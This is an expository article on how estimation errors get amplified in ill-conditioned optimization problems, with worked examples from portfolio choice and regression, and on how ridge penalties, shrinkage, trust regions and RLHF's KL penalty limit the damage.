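# Regularization, shrinkage and trust regions as remedies for errors in ill-conditioned objectives

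## How a small error in an objective becomes a large error in the choice

Regularization, shrinkage and trust-region methods are ways of optimizing an objective that is not known exactly. An objective is a function that assigns a number to every available choice, and optimizing it means finding the choice with the highest number. In practice the function is nearly always an estimate. An investor works from forecasts of returns, and a company training a language model works from a score that a second model has learned from human ratings. A small error in the estimate leads to an error in the choice, and the second error is sometimes far larger. Its size depends on how sharply the objective falls away from its peak. If the objective is nearly flat there, a small error can move the peak a long way. All three methods keep the choice near a starting point that already seems acceptable, which limits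 how far wrong it can be.

Researchers in several fields have found this problem and named it separately. In finance, Fonseca (2026) notes in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* that Michaud called the standard method of portfolio choice an "error-maximiser" in 1989. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers want, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that optimization magnifies small gaps between the goals people state and the goals they have. They identify this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For an objective with a single smooth peak, a short formula gives the magnification.

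### Slope, curvature and flat directions

Suppose a household decides how much to buy of many goods, and the value of a basket is the benefit of the goods minus their price. The gradient of this objective has one entry for each good, which is the value that one more unit would add. At the best basket every entry is zero, because one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. The curvature matrix, or Hessian, H gives the rate at which these entries fall as the quantities rise. It is the matrix of second derivatives, with the sign flipped so that a peak has positive curvature.

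If the household overrates every good by 20 cents a unit, it will keep buying each one until another unit is really worth 20 cents less than its price. For salt, this means only a few extra spoonfuls, because a kitchen soon has enough. The same 20-cent error leads to many extra film rentals, because the twentieth film is almost as welcome as the fifteenth.

Flat directions are often harder to spot than this, because they can involve changing several goods at once. Suppose the household drinks two brands of coffee that taste nearly alike, and the curvature matrix for the pair has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). The diagonal entries, 5.05, mean that further packets of either brand lose value quickly. The off-diagonal entries, 4.95, mean that buying a packet of one brand lowers the value of further packets of the other almost as much as of its own. An eigenvector is a direction in which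 a matrix acts like multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue. This matrix has one eigenvector for buying equally more of both brands, with eigenvalue 10, and one for swapping one brand for the other, with eigenvalue 0.1. So the total amount of coffee matters a good deal and the split hardly matters, which can't be seen from the diagonal entries alone.

An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is a flat direction. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 100, and a problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Near-substitutes are a common cause of ill-conditioning. For example, *Basis Immunity* (2025), a paper on portfolio construction, cites highly correlated assets as a case where inverting the matrix amplifies errors.

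### The cost of a wrong slope

The simplest objective with a slope and a curvature is

U(x) = b'x − ½x'Hx

where x is the list of quantities, b is the gradient at x = 0, and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row so that b'x is an ordinary weighted sum. All eigenvalues of H are positive, so U has one peak. The effect of a slope error ε, the difference between the gradients of the estimated and the true objective, follows in four steps.

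1. The gradient of U is b − Hx. Setting it to zero gives the true optimum, x* = H⁻¹b.
2. The estimated objective Û has slope b + ε in place of b. Its optimum is H⁻¹(b + ε), which equals x* + H⁻¹ε. The choice is therefore off by H⁻¹ε.
3. At a distance d from the true optimum, the true value is U(x*) + (b − Hx*)'d − ½d'Hd. The middle term vanishes because the gradient at x* is zero, and this leaves a loss of ½d'Hd.
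4. Putting d = H⁻¹ε into that expression gives a loss of ½ε'H⁻¹ε.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. The choice is off by ε/h and the loss is ε²/(2h). If the errors are random with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each direction, the average loss along this eigenvector is σ²/(2h), and the total average loss is the sum over all eigenvectors.

A given error in the objective does more harm in a flatter direction, even though the objective changes less there. Missing the optimum by a distance d worsens the objective by ½hd², where h is the curvature, so a miss of fixed length matters little when h is small. But the miss caused by a given error grows as 1/h, so d² grows as 1/h² and the loss ½hd² grows as 1/h.

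Economists have long used this result to calculate the loss from a tax. If every unit costs the same to supply, a tax of t per unit makes buyers purchase less than the best quantity. The lost value is ½t² divided by the slope of the demand curve, so the loss is larger when the curve is flatter.

*Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2024) analyzes an investor who maximizes expected return minus a penalty on variance. The slope is then the vector of expected returns, and H is the covariance matrix of the returns (how they vary together) times twice the investor's risk aversion. The paper derives the utility of a portfolio built on wrong forecasts, and subtracting this from the utility of the ideal portfolio gives ½ε'H⁻¹ε again.

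*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) covers small errors in more general objectives, with constraints. The inverse curvature first rescales the error, amplifying it in flat directions and suppressing it in steep ones. A projection then removes the part that the constraints make irrelevant, but this can leave the amplified error in place. If the two coffees have the same price and the household must spend a fixed sum on them, overrating both equally has no effect. The error about which brand is better remains, and it lies along the flat direction.

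### A worked example

Let H be diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, and let the true optimum be (1, 1). The decision-maker starts from the anchor (0, 0), the choice in place before any optimizing. The true slope b is then (10, 0.1). Suppose the estimated slope is too high by 0.3 in both directions.

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gain available between anchor and optimum | 5 | 0.05 |
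| Choice under the estimated objective | 1.03 | 4 |
| Distance from the true optimum | 0.03 | 3 |
| Loss from the slope error | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| Net true gain over the anchor | 4.9955 | −0.40 |

The two losses differ by a factor of 100, which is the condition number. The last row matters more in practice. In the flat direction, staying at 0 would have lost only 0.05 relative to the optimum, while optimizing lost 0.45. The decision-maker can't see this from the estimated objective, which rises by 0.8 in the move from 0 to 4 while the true value falls by 0.4. The sign of the error doesn't affect the loss. With a slope error of −0.3, the flat coordinate goes to −2, which is also 3 away from the optimum.

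Moving in a given direction helps only if the loss ε²/(2h) is smaller than the available gain, ½h(x*)². Equivalently, the slope error ε must be smaller in size than hx*, the true slope at the anchor. An error of 0.3 is small compared with the true slope of 10 in the steep direction, but it is three times the true slope of 0.1 in the flat direction, so moving helps only in the steep direction. Because the true slope can't be observed, applying this rule requires indirect tests.

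The coffee problem is this example rotated by 45 degrees. Overrating both brands by 0.21 per packet leads the household to buy 0.02 packets too many of each. Overrating one brand by 0.21 and underrating the other by 0.21 leads it to buy about 2.1 packets too many of the first and 2.1 too few of the second. The loss is then a hundred times larger than when both brands are overrated.

In portfolio selection, the estimated slope of the objective can be too inaccurate to use. *Covariance Matrix Analysis for Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2024) reports a 2003 finding by Jagannathan and Ma that the errors in estimated mean returns are so large that an investor loses nothing by ignoring the means. The investor still optimizes using the covariance matrix, but drops the mean-return term, which supplies the slope.

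### What the condition number does and doesn't measure

Turing introduced the condition number of a matrix in 1948 to study rounding errors. According to *Review of Turing (1948)* (Bueler, 2013), he was mainly concerned with Hotelling's alarming 1943 estimate that solving n equations requires 0.6n extra decimal digits, or 600 for a thousand equations. Turing tried to show that errors do not generally grow this fast. The condition number measures how much a given matrix amplifies them.

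UConn's course note *Condition number of a matrix* (2018) gives a small example. The equations 4.1x + 2.8y = 4.1 and 9.7x + 6.6y = 9.7 have the solution (1, 0). Raising the first right-hand side from 4.1 to 4.11 changes the solution to (0.34, 0.97). The condition number is about 1,623, calculated from singular values instead of eigenvalues because the matrix is not symmetric. As a proportion of its original length, the solution vector changes about 1,235 times as much as the vector of right-hand sides.

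That figure is below the condition number, 1,623, which is the upper limit on relative amplification. Higham (2020) points out in *What Is a Condition Number?* that small changes in the input of an ill-conditioned problem can produce large changes in the output but need not. In the worked example, a slope error confined to the steep direction does almost no harm, whatever the condition number.

The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute level of the curvature. If both entries of H were 0.1, the condition number would be 1, the lowest possible value, yet a slope error of 0.3 would cause a loss of 0.45 in each direction. A high condition number means that some directions amplify errors far more than others, but the size of the loss depends on the slope error and on the small eigenvalues themselves.

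### The cost of a wrong curvature

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker knows H and is wrong only about the slope. The curvature is usually an estimate too, and the condition number matters for errors in both. Higham (2019) explains in *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* that it measures how sensitive the solution is to errors in the data and how sensitive the inverse is to errors in the matrix.

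Suppose the slope in the worked example is now correct, but someone estimates the flat curvature as 0.02 instead of 0.1. The computed optimum is then 0.1/0.02 = 5 instead of 1, and the loss is ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8. Underestimating the steep curvature by the same 0.08, as 9.92 instead of 10, moves the choice from 1 to about 1.008, for a loss of roughly 0.0003.

If the estimated matrix is H + E, the choice is off by exactly −(H + E)⁻¹Ex*. A curvature error thus acts like a slope error of −Ex*, except that it is multiplied by the inverse of the estimated matrix instead of the true one. This makes the direction of the error important. Estimating a curvature of 0.1 as 0.02 gives a loss of 0.8, while estimating it as 0.18, an equal error in the other direction, puts the choice at 0.56 and gives a loss of about 0.01. Overestimating curvature in this example leaves the choice between the anchor and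 the optimum, so the loss can never exceed the 0.05 lost by staying at the anchor, but the loss from underestimating it has no such limit. Combining the estimate of 0.02 with the earlier slope error of 0.3 puts the choice at 20, with a loss of 18.

A negative estimate is worse still, because the estimated objective then has no peak. Schmelzer and Hauser (2013) put this first on their list of common mistakes in *Seven Sins in Portfolio Optimization*. A single negative eigenvalue in a covariance matrix describes a portfolio with negative risk, and the computed optimum is to hold an unlimited amount of it. They also warn that when some eigenvalues are very small, tiny changes in the matrix can greatly rotate the corresponding eigenvectors.

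Suppose that, in the worked example, both eigenvalues keep their true values, 10 and 0.1, but the estimated eigenvectors are rotated by one degree. A small part of the large slope, 10, then falls along the estimated flat direction. This moves the flat coordinate of the choice from 1 to −0.73 and causes a loss of 0.15, three times the gain that was available in that direction.

This effect can become severe when there are many variables. Gurdogan and Shkolnik (2024), in *The Quadratic Optimization Bias of Large Covariance Matrices*, study the same quadratic objective with an estimated matrix in which a few eigenvalues grow with the number of variables. Unless the estimate is corrected in a particular way, the true value of the computed optimum typically falls without bound as variables are added, while the best attainable value rises without bound. This depends mainly on the accuracy of the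 leading eigenvectors, and less on that of the eigenvalues. The result is a limit for one family of matrices rather than a forecast for any given problem, but it shows that the effect need not average out.

Some curvature errors are harmless. Fonseca considers the portfolio with the lowest variance among those whose weights sum to one, and shows that to first order an error E affects the choice only through its product with the optimal weights. If the estimate is wrong only by a common factor, the portfolio doesn't change, because the constraint on the weights fixes their scale. Without that constraint, dividing H by five would multiply every coordinate of the choice by five.

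It is not fully settled whether slopes or curvatures need more care, although the usual answer in finance is slopes. Fonseca calls it a central finding that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. Lee, Bae and Jeon review more mixed evidence. Early experiments that perturbed each input pointed to the means, but a later analysis found that the relative weight of covariance errors depends mainly on the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk), and recent work attributes the larger role to correlations. The disagreement may arise because, in the quadratic model, a slope error enters unchanged, whereas a curvature error is multiplied by x*, the optimal position under the true objective, and so matters more when that position is large.

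### What the four remedies share

In the flat direction of the example, where the curvature h is 0.1, each unit of error in the slope moves the choice by 1/h = 10 units. Four families of remedy reduce this sensitivity, the effective inverse curvature, by keeping the solution close to an anchor point.

- A Tikhonov or ridge penalty subtracts ½λ times the squared distance from the anchor. The response becomes 1/(h + λ), which cannot exceed 1/λ however flat the objective is.
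- Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage pulls an estimated covariance matrix toward a simple, well-conditioned one, and so raises the smallest eigenvalues before anyone inverts the matrix.
- Trust-region methods cap the length of a step away from the current point, and proximal methods charge for that length.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a model of human ratings, developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The anchor is the model as it was before this training.

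Restraining the choice means giving up some gain, and the amount also depends on the curvature. In the example, freezing the flat coordinate at 0 gives up a gain of 0.05 and avoids a loss of 0.45, while freezing the steep coordinate gives up a gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 0.0045. A remedy is worth using only if it restrains the flat coordinate much more than the steep one.

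## Finding out whether errors are being amplified

In the worked example, the true objective showed that it was right to optimize the steep coordinate and leave the flat one at the anchor. A real decision-maker doesn't have the true objective but can use three checks instead, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. Comparing the likely error with the slope at the anchor takes a little arithmetic. Solving the problem again with altered inputs takes computing time, and comparing predicted with realized value requires real outcomes.

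### Comparing the error with the slope at the anchor

Moving along an eigenvector with curvature h helps only if the slope error |ε| is smaller than h|x* − x0|, the size of the true slope at the anchor x0. In practice, we have an estimate of that slope and perhaps its standard error σ. Moving helps on average only if the true slope squared exceeds σ². The squared estimate averages the true slope squared plus σ², so we require it to exceed 2σ², which means the estimate must be more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The estimated slopes in the example are 10.3 and 0.4. With σ = 0.3, they are 34 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the flat direction narrowly fails this test. It would sometimes pass by luck. If the errors are normally distributed, a direction with a true slope of 0.1 passes about 18% of the time.

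Economists have a stricter version for regression coefficients, the signal-to-noise test, which Belsley (1982) introduced in *Assessing the presence of harmful collinearity and other forms of weak data*. *Collinearity Diagnostics in gretl* (Adkins, Waters and Hill, 2015) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the true coefficient divided by the standard error of its estimate. With the anchor at zero, the coefficient corresponds to x* and the standard error to σ/h, so the ratio is hx*/σ, the same comparison as above. Belsley's test checks whether this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, whereas an ordinary significance test checks only whether the coefficient differs from zero. For a threshold of 1, a 5% error rate and a large sample, the estimated ratio has to be above about 2.65. The steep direction passes easily, but the flat one fails because its ratio is only 1.3.

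Adkins and colleagues list four possible causes of a failure: a coefficient near zero, noisy outcomes, near-duplicate variables, and a variable that hardly varies in the data. You can't tell which one is responsible from the failure alone. The cause matters for deciding what further data to collect, but not for deciding whether to move.

More importantly, σ covers only errors that vary from sample to sample. If human raters consistently overrate long answers, collecting more ratings will shrink the standard error without bringing the slope closer to its true value.

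### Solving again with altered inputs

Often nobody has a standard error for the slope, and the comparison above doesn't cover errors in the curvature. An analyst can usually still give a plausible range for each input, then vary the inputs within those ranges, solve the problem again, and see which parts of the solution change.

The justification goes back at least to *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity* (Belsley and Klema, 1974), which points out that a published national income of 1.054 trillion dollars is indistinguishable from 1.0542 or 1.0539 trillion. Datasets that differ only within their known accuracy are equally valid, and so are the results computed from them. If those results differ widely, the data don't support any one of them.

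In the worked example, changing the estimated slopes by 0.3 either way moves the steep coordinate from 1.00 to 1.06 and the flat one from 1 to 7. Changing the curvatures by 0.08 either way moves the steep coordinate from about 1.02 to 1.04 and the flat one from 2.2 to 20.

When the flat direction involves several goods, looking at each quantity separately can be misleading. Suppose the household that drinks two similar coffees raises its valuation of one brand by 0.3 per packet. It buys about 1.5 more packets of that brand and 1.5 fewer of the other, while the total rises by only 0.03. The total is well determined even though both quantities look unreliable. Tracking the solution along the eigenvectors shows this directly. The inputs also have to be varied one at a time, because raising both valuations by 0.3 moves each quantity by only 0.03 and hides the sensitivity.

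For a linear regression, a formula can replace the repeated solving. The variance of each coefficient is a sum with one term per eigenvalue, and each term is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Adkins and colleagues recommend calculating what share of each coefficient's variance comes from the smallest eigenvalues. If the coffee matrix came from a regression, the flat direction would account for 99% of the variance of each brand's coefficient. A coefficient is safe if the smallest eigenvalues contribute only a small share of its variance, however small those eigenvalues are.

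A large swing d in the choice may cause only a small loss, so one should calculate the loss, ½hd², where h is the objective's curvature in the direction of the swing, before deciding whether the swing matters.

A stable solution can still be a bad one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two towns for each arriving refugee. The outcome depends on a personal trait, not on the town. Nearly everyone in the past went to town B, so the data can hardly distinguish an effect the trait has in both towns from one it has only in B. A ridge penalty splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The fitted model predicts past outcomes accurately, and refitting it on fresh samples gives nearly the same coefficients. But it predicts that people with low values of the trait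 would do better in town A, when the true gain from sending them there is zero. Without the penalty, the coefficients would have varied wildly between samples, which would have revealed the problem. The perturbation check should therefore be run on the unpenalized objective, before the remedy is applied.

### Comparing promised with realized value

The promised gain is the improvement over the anchor under the estimated objective, and the realized gain is the improvement under the true objective. We set the anchor to zero and write x̂ for the optimum of the estimated objective.

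1. The two objectives differ only in slope, so Û(x) − U(x) = ε'x.
2. The choice is x̂ = x* + H⁻¹ε. The promised gain therefore exceeds the realized gain by ε'x* + ε'H⁻¹ε.
3. If the slope error has mean zero, the term ε'x* averages out. The expected shortfall is the average of ε'H⁻¹ε, or σ²/h summed over the eigenvectors.

The expected shortfall is twice the expected loss. Half of it arises because the predicted value is above the best attainable value, and the other half because the chosen solution's actual value is below it. The table shows the worked example with both positive and negative errors.

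| Direction and slope error | Promised gain | Realized gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, +0.3 | 5.3045 | 4.9955 | 0.309 |
| Steep, −0.3 | 4.7045 | 4.9955 | −0.291 |
| Flat, +0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Flat, −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The average shortfall is 0.009 in the steep direction and 0.9 in the flat one, twice the losses of 0.0045 and 0.45. A single comparison can mislead, since in the steep direction the realized gain falls 0.309 short of the promised gain in one case and exceeds it in the other. Averaged over many decisions, the midpoint between promised and realized gain equals the available gain, which is 5 in the steep direction and 0.05 in the flat one.

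*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) proves a general version for decisions fitted to n observations. To a first approximation, the average shortfall is the sum of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹J, divided by n, where J measures how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next. This is again the average of ε'H⁻¹ε, because the slope error ε is an average over n observations and so has covariance J/n. Constraints on the choice reduce the shortfall. The paper uses the formula to estimate the shortfall from the original data, before outcomes are known. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected prediction was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic, while the corrected figure was accurate enough to identify the best setting. Like the standard error, this correction covers only sampling error.

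The choice disappoints even when the estimated slope is right on average, because an error that makes a direction look better than it is also leads the decision-maker to go further in that direction. The choice therefore contains too much of whatever the estimate overrates.

The same thing happens when someone picks from a short list, where it is called the optimizer's curse. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the figures in their 2006 paper for three options whose estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. An estimate is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive, so the highest is usually an overestimate even though no single estimate is biased. The average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation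 apart and to 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original paper had put these two figures at 0.22 and 0.05. The overestimate grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations on average with 30 equally good ones.

A choice can disappoint without being a mistake. When three options are equally good, picking any of them loses nothing, even though the winner's estimated value was 0.85 too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the difference between the best true value and the true value of the option chosen. The shortfall is twice the loss for a smooth quadratic peak, but not for choices in general. Finding out whether optimizing helped requires comparing the realized value of the choice with that of the anchor.

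The realized value also has to come from real outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from a decade of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them the reported improvement was itself a model's prediction, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision.

Fitting a second model on separate data only partly solves the problem. The second model's random errors are unrelated to those that shaped the choice, so they average out, but a systematic error δ that both models share still inflates the estimated gain, by δ'x* + δ'H⁻¹δ on average. Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in 43 locations, with outcomes arranged so that no placement policy could raise employment. Model-based methods still estimated gains of around 60%, in the same range as the 22–75% in published studies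 of real placements. This doesn't show that the published gains are false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since developed estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions.

Such estimates use the past cases in which a person received the placement that the new policy would have assigned, and weight each case by the inverse of that placement's probability. The method requires past placements to have been random, with known probabilities. It is unbiased, but it is very noisy when there are many options, because few past placements match the new policy.

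### Condition numbers and correlations

The condition number can't replace these checks, because it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we measure the second good of the worked example in units ten times larger. Its curvature rises from 0.1 to 10, because the second derivative grows with the square of the unit, and the condition number falls from 100 to 1. The slope error grows from 0.3 to 3, so the loss is still 3²/(2 × 10) = 0.45. The comparison at the anchor doesn't change either, since the true slope is now 1 and the error is still three times as large.

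The condition number is more useful when computed in units that give errors in the gradient the same spread in every direction. In those units, errors do more damage in flatter directions. The common precaution of rescaling all variables to the same length ignores the size of the errors.

A large condition number is harmless if the slope errors shrink in proportion to the curvature. With slope errors of 0.3 in the steep direction and 0.003 in the flat one, both coordinates are off by 0.03. The losses are only 0.0045 and 0.000045, although the condition number is still 100. In ordinary regression, the slope errors shrink more slowly, with the square root of the curvature, so the average loss is the same in every direction. This is why a regression with near-duplicate variables can predict well for cases like those in its data even though its individual coefficients are unreliable.

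Rules of thumb don't reliably show whether errors are being amplified. Adkins and colleagues report a guideline for regression that takes the square root of the eigenvalue ratio and treats values of 30 and above as a warning. For the coffee problem this figure is 10, on the border between weak and moderate, yet optimizing the split between the brands can lose nine times what it could have gained.

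A high correlation between the estimated and the true objective is equally weak evidence that errors are not being amplified. If we draw choices at random around the anchor of the worked example, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the correlation is above 0.999. Nearly all the variation in value comes from the steep direction, so the correlation gives almost no information about the flat one.

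The correlation between score and true value across all options can also differ from the correlation among the top scorers, the ones an optimizer selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that as selection gets stricter, the correlation among top scorers fades very slowly if the errors are normally distributed, but can turn negative if extreme errors are common enough. Even a correlation that fades to zero doesn't prove harm, since Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a "benign" case in which it vanishes among the top scorers while their average true value keeps rising.

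## Adding a quadratic penalty: Tikhonov and ridge regularization

When the checks show that errors largely determine where the optimum lands, the simplest remedy is to charge for distance. The decision-maker picks an anchor x0 and a penalty strength λ, and maximizes

Û(x) − ½λ‖x − x0‖²

where ‖x − x0‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the choice and the anchor. In a steep direction, the charge is small compared with the value at stake and hardly changes the choice. In a flat direction, it outweighs the objective and keeps the choice near the anchor.

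### Two origins

The penalty is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who wrote *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963). A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Sharpening a blurred photograph is ill-posed because blurring nearly erases fine detail, so reversing the blur magnifies small errors in the recorded image.

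Statisticians call the same method ridge regression. Arthur Hoerl proposed it in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard worked out the theory in *Ridge Regression* (1970). They were concerned that regressions on near-duplicate variables gave coefficients that made no sense in terms of the physics or chemistry of the process. An analyst could treat such an equation as a black box, good only for prediction, and warn users not to take its derivatives. Hoerl and Kennard called this "a useless caution in practice" because engineers often wanted the equation in order to control and optimize the process.

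In regression, the choice x is the list of coefficients, the estimated objective is minus half the squared prediction error on the data, and the anchor is usually zero.

### The filter factor

The penalized optimum follows from the quadratic model in a few steps.

1. The gradient of the penalized objective is b + ε − Hx − λ(x − x0). At the optimum it is zero.
2. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the true slope b equals hx*. Substituting this and solving gives x − x0 = (h(x* − x0) + ε)/(h + λ).
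3. Without the penalty, the move from the anchor would be x* − x0 + ε/h. The penalized move is this one multiplied by h/(h + λ).

The fraction h/(h + λ) is the filter factor. It is close to 1 where the curvature is much larger than λ, one half where the two are equal, and close to 0 where the curvature is much smaller. (Stopping an iterative optimizer early has a similar effect.)

In the worked example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a penalty of λ = 0.41 gives filter factors of 0.96 and 0.20. With a slope error of 0.3, the flat coordinate is 0.78 instead of 4, and with an error of −0.3, it is −0.39 instead of −2. The penalty hardly changes the steep coordinate, which goes from 1.03 to 0.99 with the positive error.

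In each direction, the filter shrinks the correct part of the estimated move and the error by the same fraction. It helps because the error makes up a larger share of the move in flat directions, which the filter shrinks most.

### The bias part and the error part

Measured from the true optimum instead of the anchor, the penalized choice is off by

(ε − λ(x* − x0))/(h + λ).

Missing the optimum by a distance d costs ½hd². If the slope error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the product of the two terms averages out, and the expected loss in this direction is

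½h(λ²(x* − x0)² + σ²)/(h + λ)².

The term with λ²(x* − x0)² is the bias part, which is present even when the estimated objective is perfect. It equals the available gain, ½h(x* − x0)², multiplied by (λ/(h + λ))², so a penalty that stops the choice halfway from x0 to x* loses only a quarter of the gain. The term with σ² is the error part, which falls steadily as λ rises.

A weak enough penalty always lowers the total. For very small λ, the bias part grows in proportion to λ², while the error part falls by an amount proportional to λ, so the penalty removes more error than it adds bias. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive λ always gives a smaller average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients than least squares does, a result known as the existence theorem. Any positive λ below σ²/α² achieves this, where σ² is here the variance of the noise in the observations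 and α is the largest true coefficient along any eigenvector.

But σ² and α are unknown, and the purpose of the regression is to estimate the coefficients. The best λ moves toward zero as the true coefficients grow, so no fixed value is safe for every problem. Hoerl and Kennard conceded that using the method implies some prior bound on the coefficients, but replied that coefficients are never infinite in practice and that people who know a process usually have some idea of what is reasonable.

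Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for the λ that minimizes expected prediction error. It sets λ equal to the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true coefficients, with weights that depend on λ. The noise variance and true coefficients are still unknown, so Timmermans and Alvarez estimate them from a preliminary regression and solve the equation by iteration.

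For the loss used here, the expected loss in a single direction is lowest at λ = σ²/(h(x* − x0)²). With σ = 0.3, this is 0.009 in the steep direction of the example and 0.9 in the flat one. Any λ below 0.009 lowers the loss in both directions, but a much larger value gives a lower total loss.

### The worked example

The table gives the expected losses when the slope error in each direction has size 0.3 and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

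| Penalty strength λ | Filter factor, steep | Filter factor, flat | Expected loss, steep | Expected loss, flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.4500 | 0.4545 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0049 | 0.1250 | 0.1299 |
| 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.0119 | 0.0496 | 0.0615 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.0379 | 0.0450 | 0.0829 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.2511 | 0.0491 | 1.3002 |

The best single value of λ is about 0.41, a compromise between the directions' separate best values of 0.009 and 0.9. A penalty with a different strength in each direction could do better, but it would have more settings to choose. At λ = 10, nearly all of the loss is bias in the steep direction, where the chosen point gets only halfway to the true minimum.

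λ doesn't have to be chosen precisely for the penalty to be useful. In this example, any positive λ up to about 3.9 gives a lower expected loss than no penalty. That range depends on how far away the true optimum is. If the steep coordinate of the optimum were 10 instead of 1, λ = 0.41 would give an expected loss of 0.83, worse than the 0.4545 without a penalty, because the penalty would shrink a large, well-supported move along with the doubtful one.

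Even at the best setting, almost none of the benefit comes from finding the optimum in the flat direction. Staying at the anchor there loses 0.05, and the penalized choice loses 0.0496. A little algebra shows when the penalized move beats the anchor on average:

λ > (σ²/(x* − x0)² − h²)/(2h).

In the flat direction, this requires λ to exceed 0.4. With a weaker penalty, the decision-maker would do better not to move in that direction. In the steep direction, the right-hand side is negative, so moving helps at any penalty strength.

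The penalty also limits the harm from errors in the curvature. If the flat curvature is again estimated as 0.02 instead of 0.1, on top of the random slope errors, the average loss in that direction is about 12 without a penalty. With λ = 0.41, the flat coordinate goes to 0.93 or −0.47, depending on the sign of the slope error, and the average loss is 0.054, barely above the 0.0496 for the correct curvature. The solution depends on the sum of the curvature and λ, so when λ is much larger than the curvature, it hardly matters whether the curvature is 0.02 or 0.1. For the same reason, a penalty can give an estimated objective with slightly negative curvature a minimum, as long as the sum is positive.

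### A limit that doesn't depend on the condition number

With no penalty, the expected loss grows without bound as the flattest direction becomes flatter. The penalty keeps the response to a slope error to at most 1/λ times the error. We can then derive a limit on the expected loss in four steps.

1. The square of h − λ is never negative, so (h + λ)² is at least 4hλ. Therefore h/(h + λ)² is at most 1/(4λ).
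2. The loss from error in one direction is ½hε²/(h + λ)², which is at most ε²/(8λ). The loss from bias is ½hλ²(x* − x0)²/(h + λ)², which is at most λ(x* − x0)²/8.
3. Summing over all directions gives at most ‖ε‖²/(8λ) for error and λ‖x* − x0‖²/8 for bias.
4. Let ‖ε‖ now stand for the root-mean-square size of the whole slope error. If the error has mean zero, the expected loss is the sum of the two parts. Setting λ = ‖ε‖/‖x* − x0‖ makes both limits equal, and the expected loss is then at most ‖ε‖‖x* − x0‖/4.

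The result contains no eigenvalue of H, so it holds for any condition number. In the worked example, ‖ε‖ is 0.42 and the distance to the optimum is 1.41, which gives λ = 0.3 and a limit of 0.15. The expected loss at that λ is 0.065. If the curvature in the flat direction were a thousand times smaller, the limit would still be 0.15, but the expected loss without a penalty would rise to about 450.

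Both limits are reached only where h = λ, so directions of intermediate curvature are now the most exposed to error. The penalty stops nearly all movement in much flatter directions, where there is little gain to lose, while in much steeper ones the objective keeps the choice close to the optimum.

The rule for λ depends on the size of the slope error and the distance to the optimum. Neither is known exactly, but rough estimates are enough. The limit rises by 25% if λ is twice or half the recommended value, and about fivefold if λ is ten times or a tenth of it.

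Systematic errors don't average out, so the bias from the penalty may add to the harm they do. The limit in that case is ‖ε‖‖x* − x0‖/2, twice as large. It still holds for any condition number, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is better than the anchor, because the largest possible improvement over the anchor may be smaller than the limit.

### Dropping flat directions altogether

Truncation is a cruder approach. It optimizes fully in every direction whose curvature is at or above a threshold and stays at the anchor in the others, so its filter factor is always 1 or 0. In the worked example, any threshold above 0.1 and up to 10 keeps the steep direction and drops the flat one. The expected loss is then 0.0045 + 0.05 = 0.0545, a little less than the 0.0615 from the best common penalty.

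Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, show that truncation with its threshold set to λ has an expected loss at most four times that of ridge. They compare the losses in each direction separately. If truncation keeps a direction, h is at least λ, so the ridge filter factor is at least one half and the error part of the ridge loss is at least a quarter of the full error that truncation accepts. If truncation drops the direction, h is below λ, so ridge moves less than halfway to the optimum and its bias part is more than a quarter of the gain that truncation gives up.

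The factor of four matters when a curvature is right at the threshold. With both methods' parameters set to 0.1, truncation keeps the example's flat direction and loses 0.4545, while ridge loses 0.1299.

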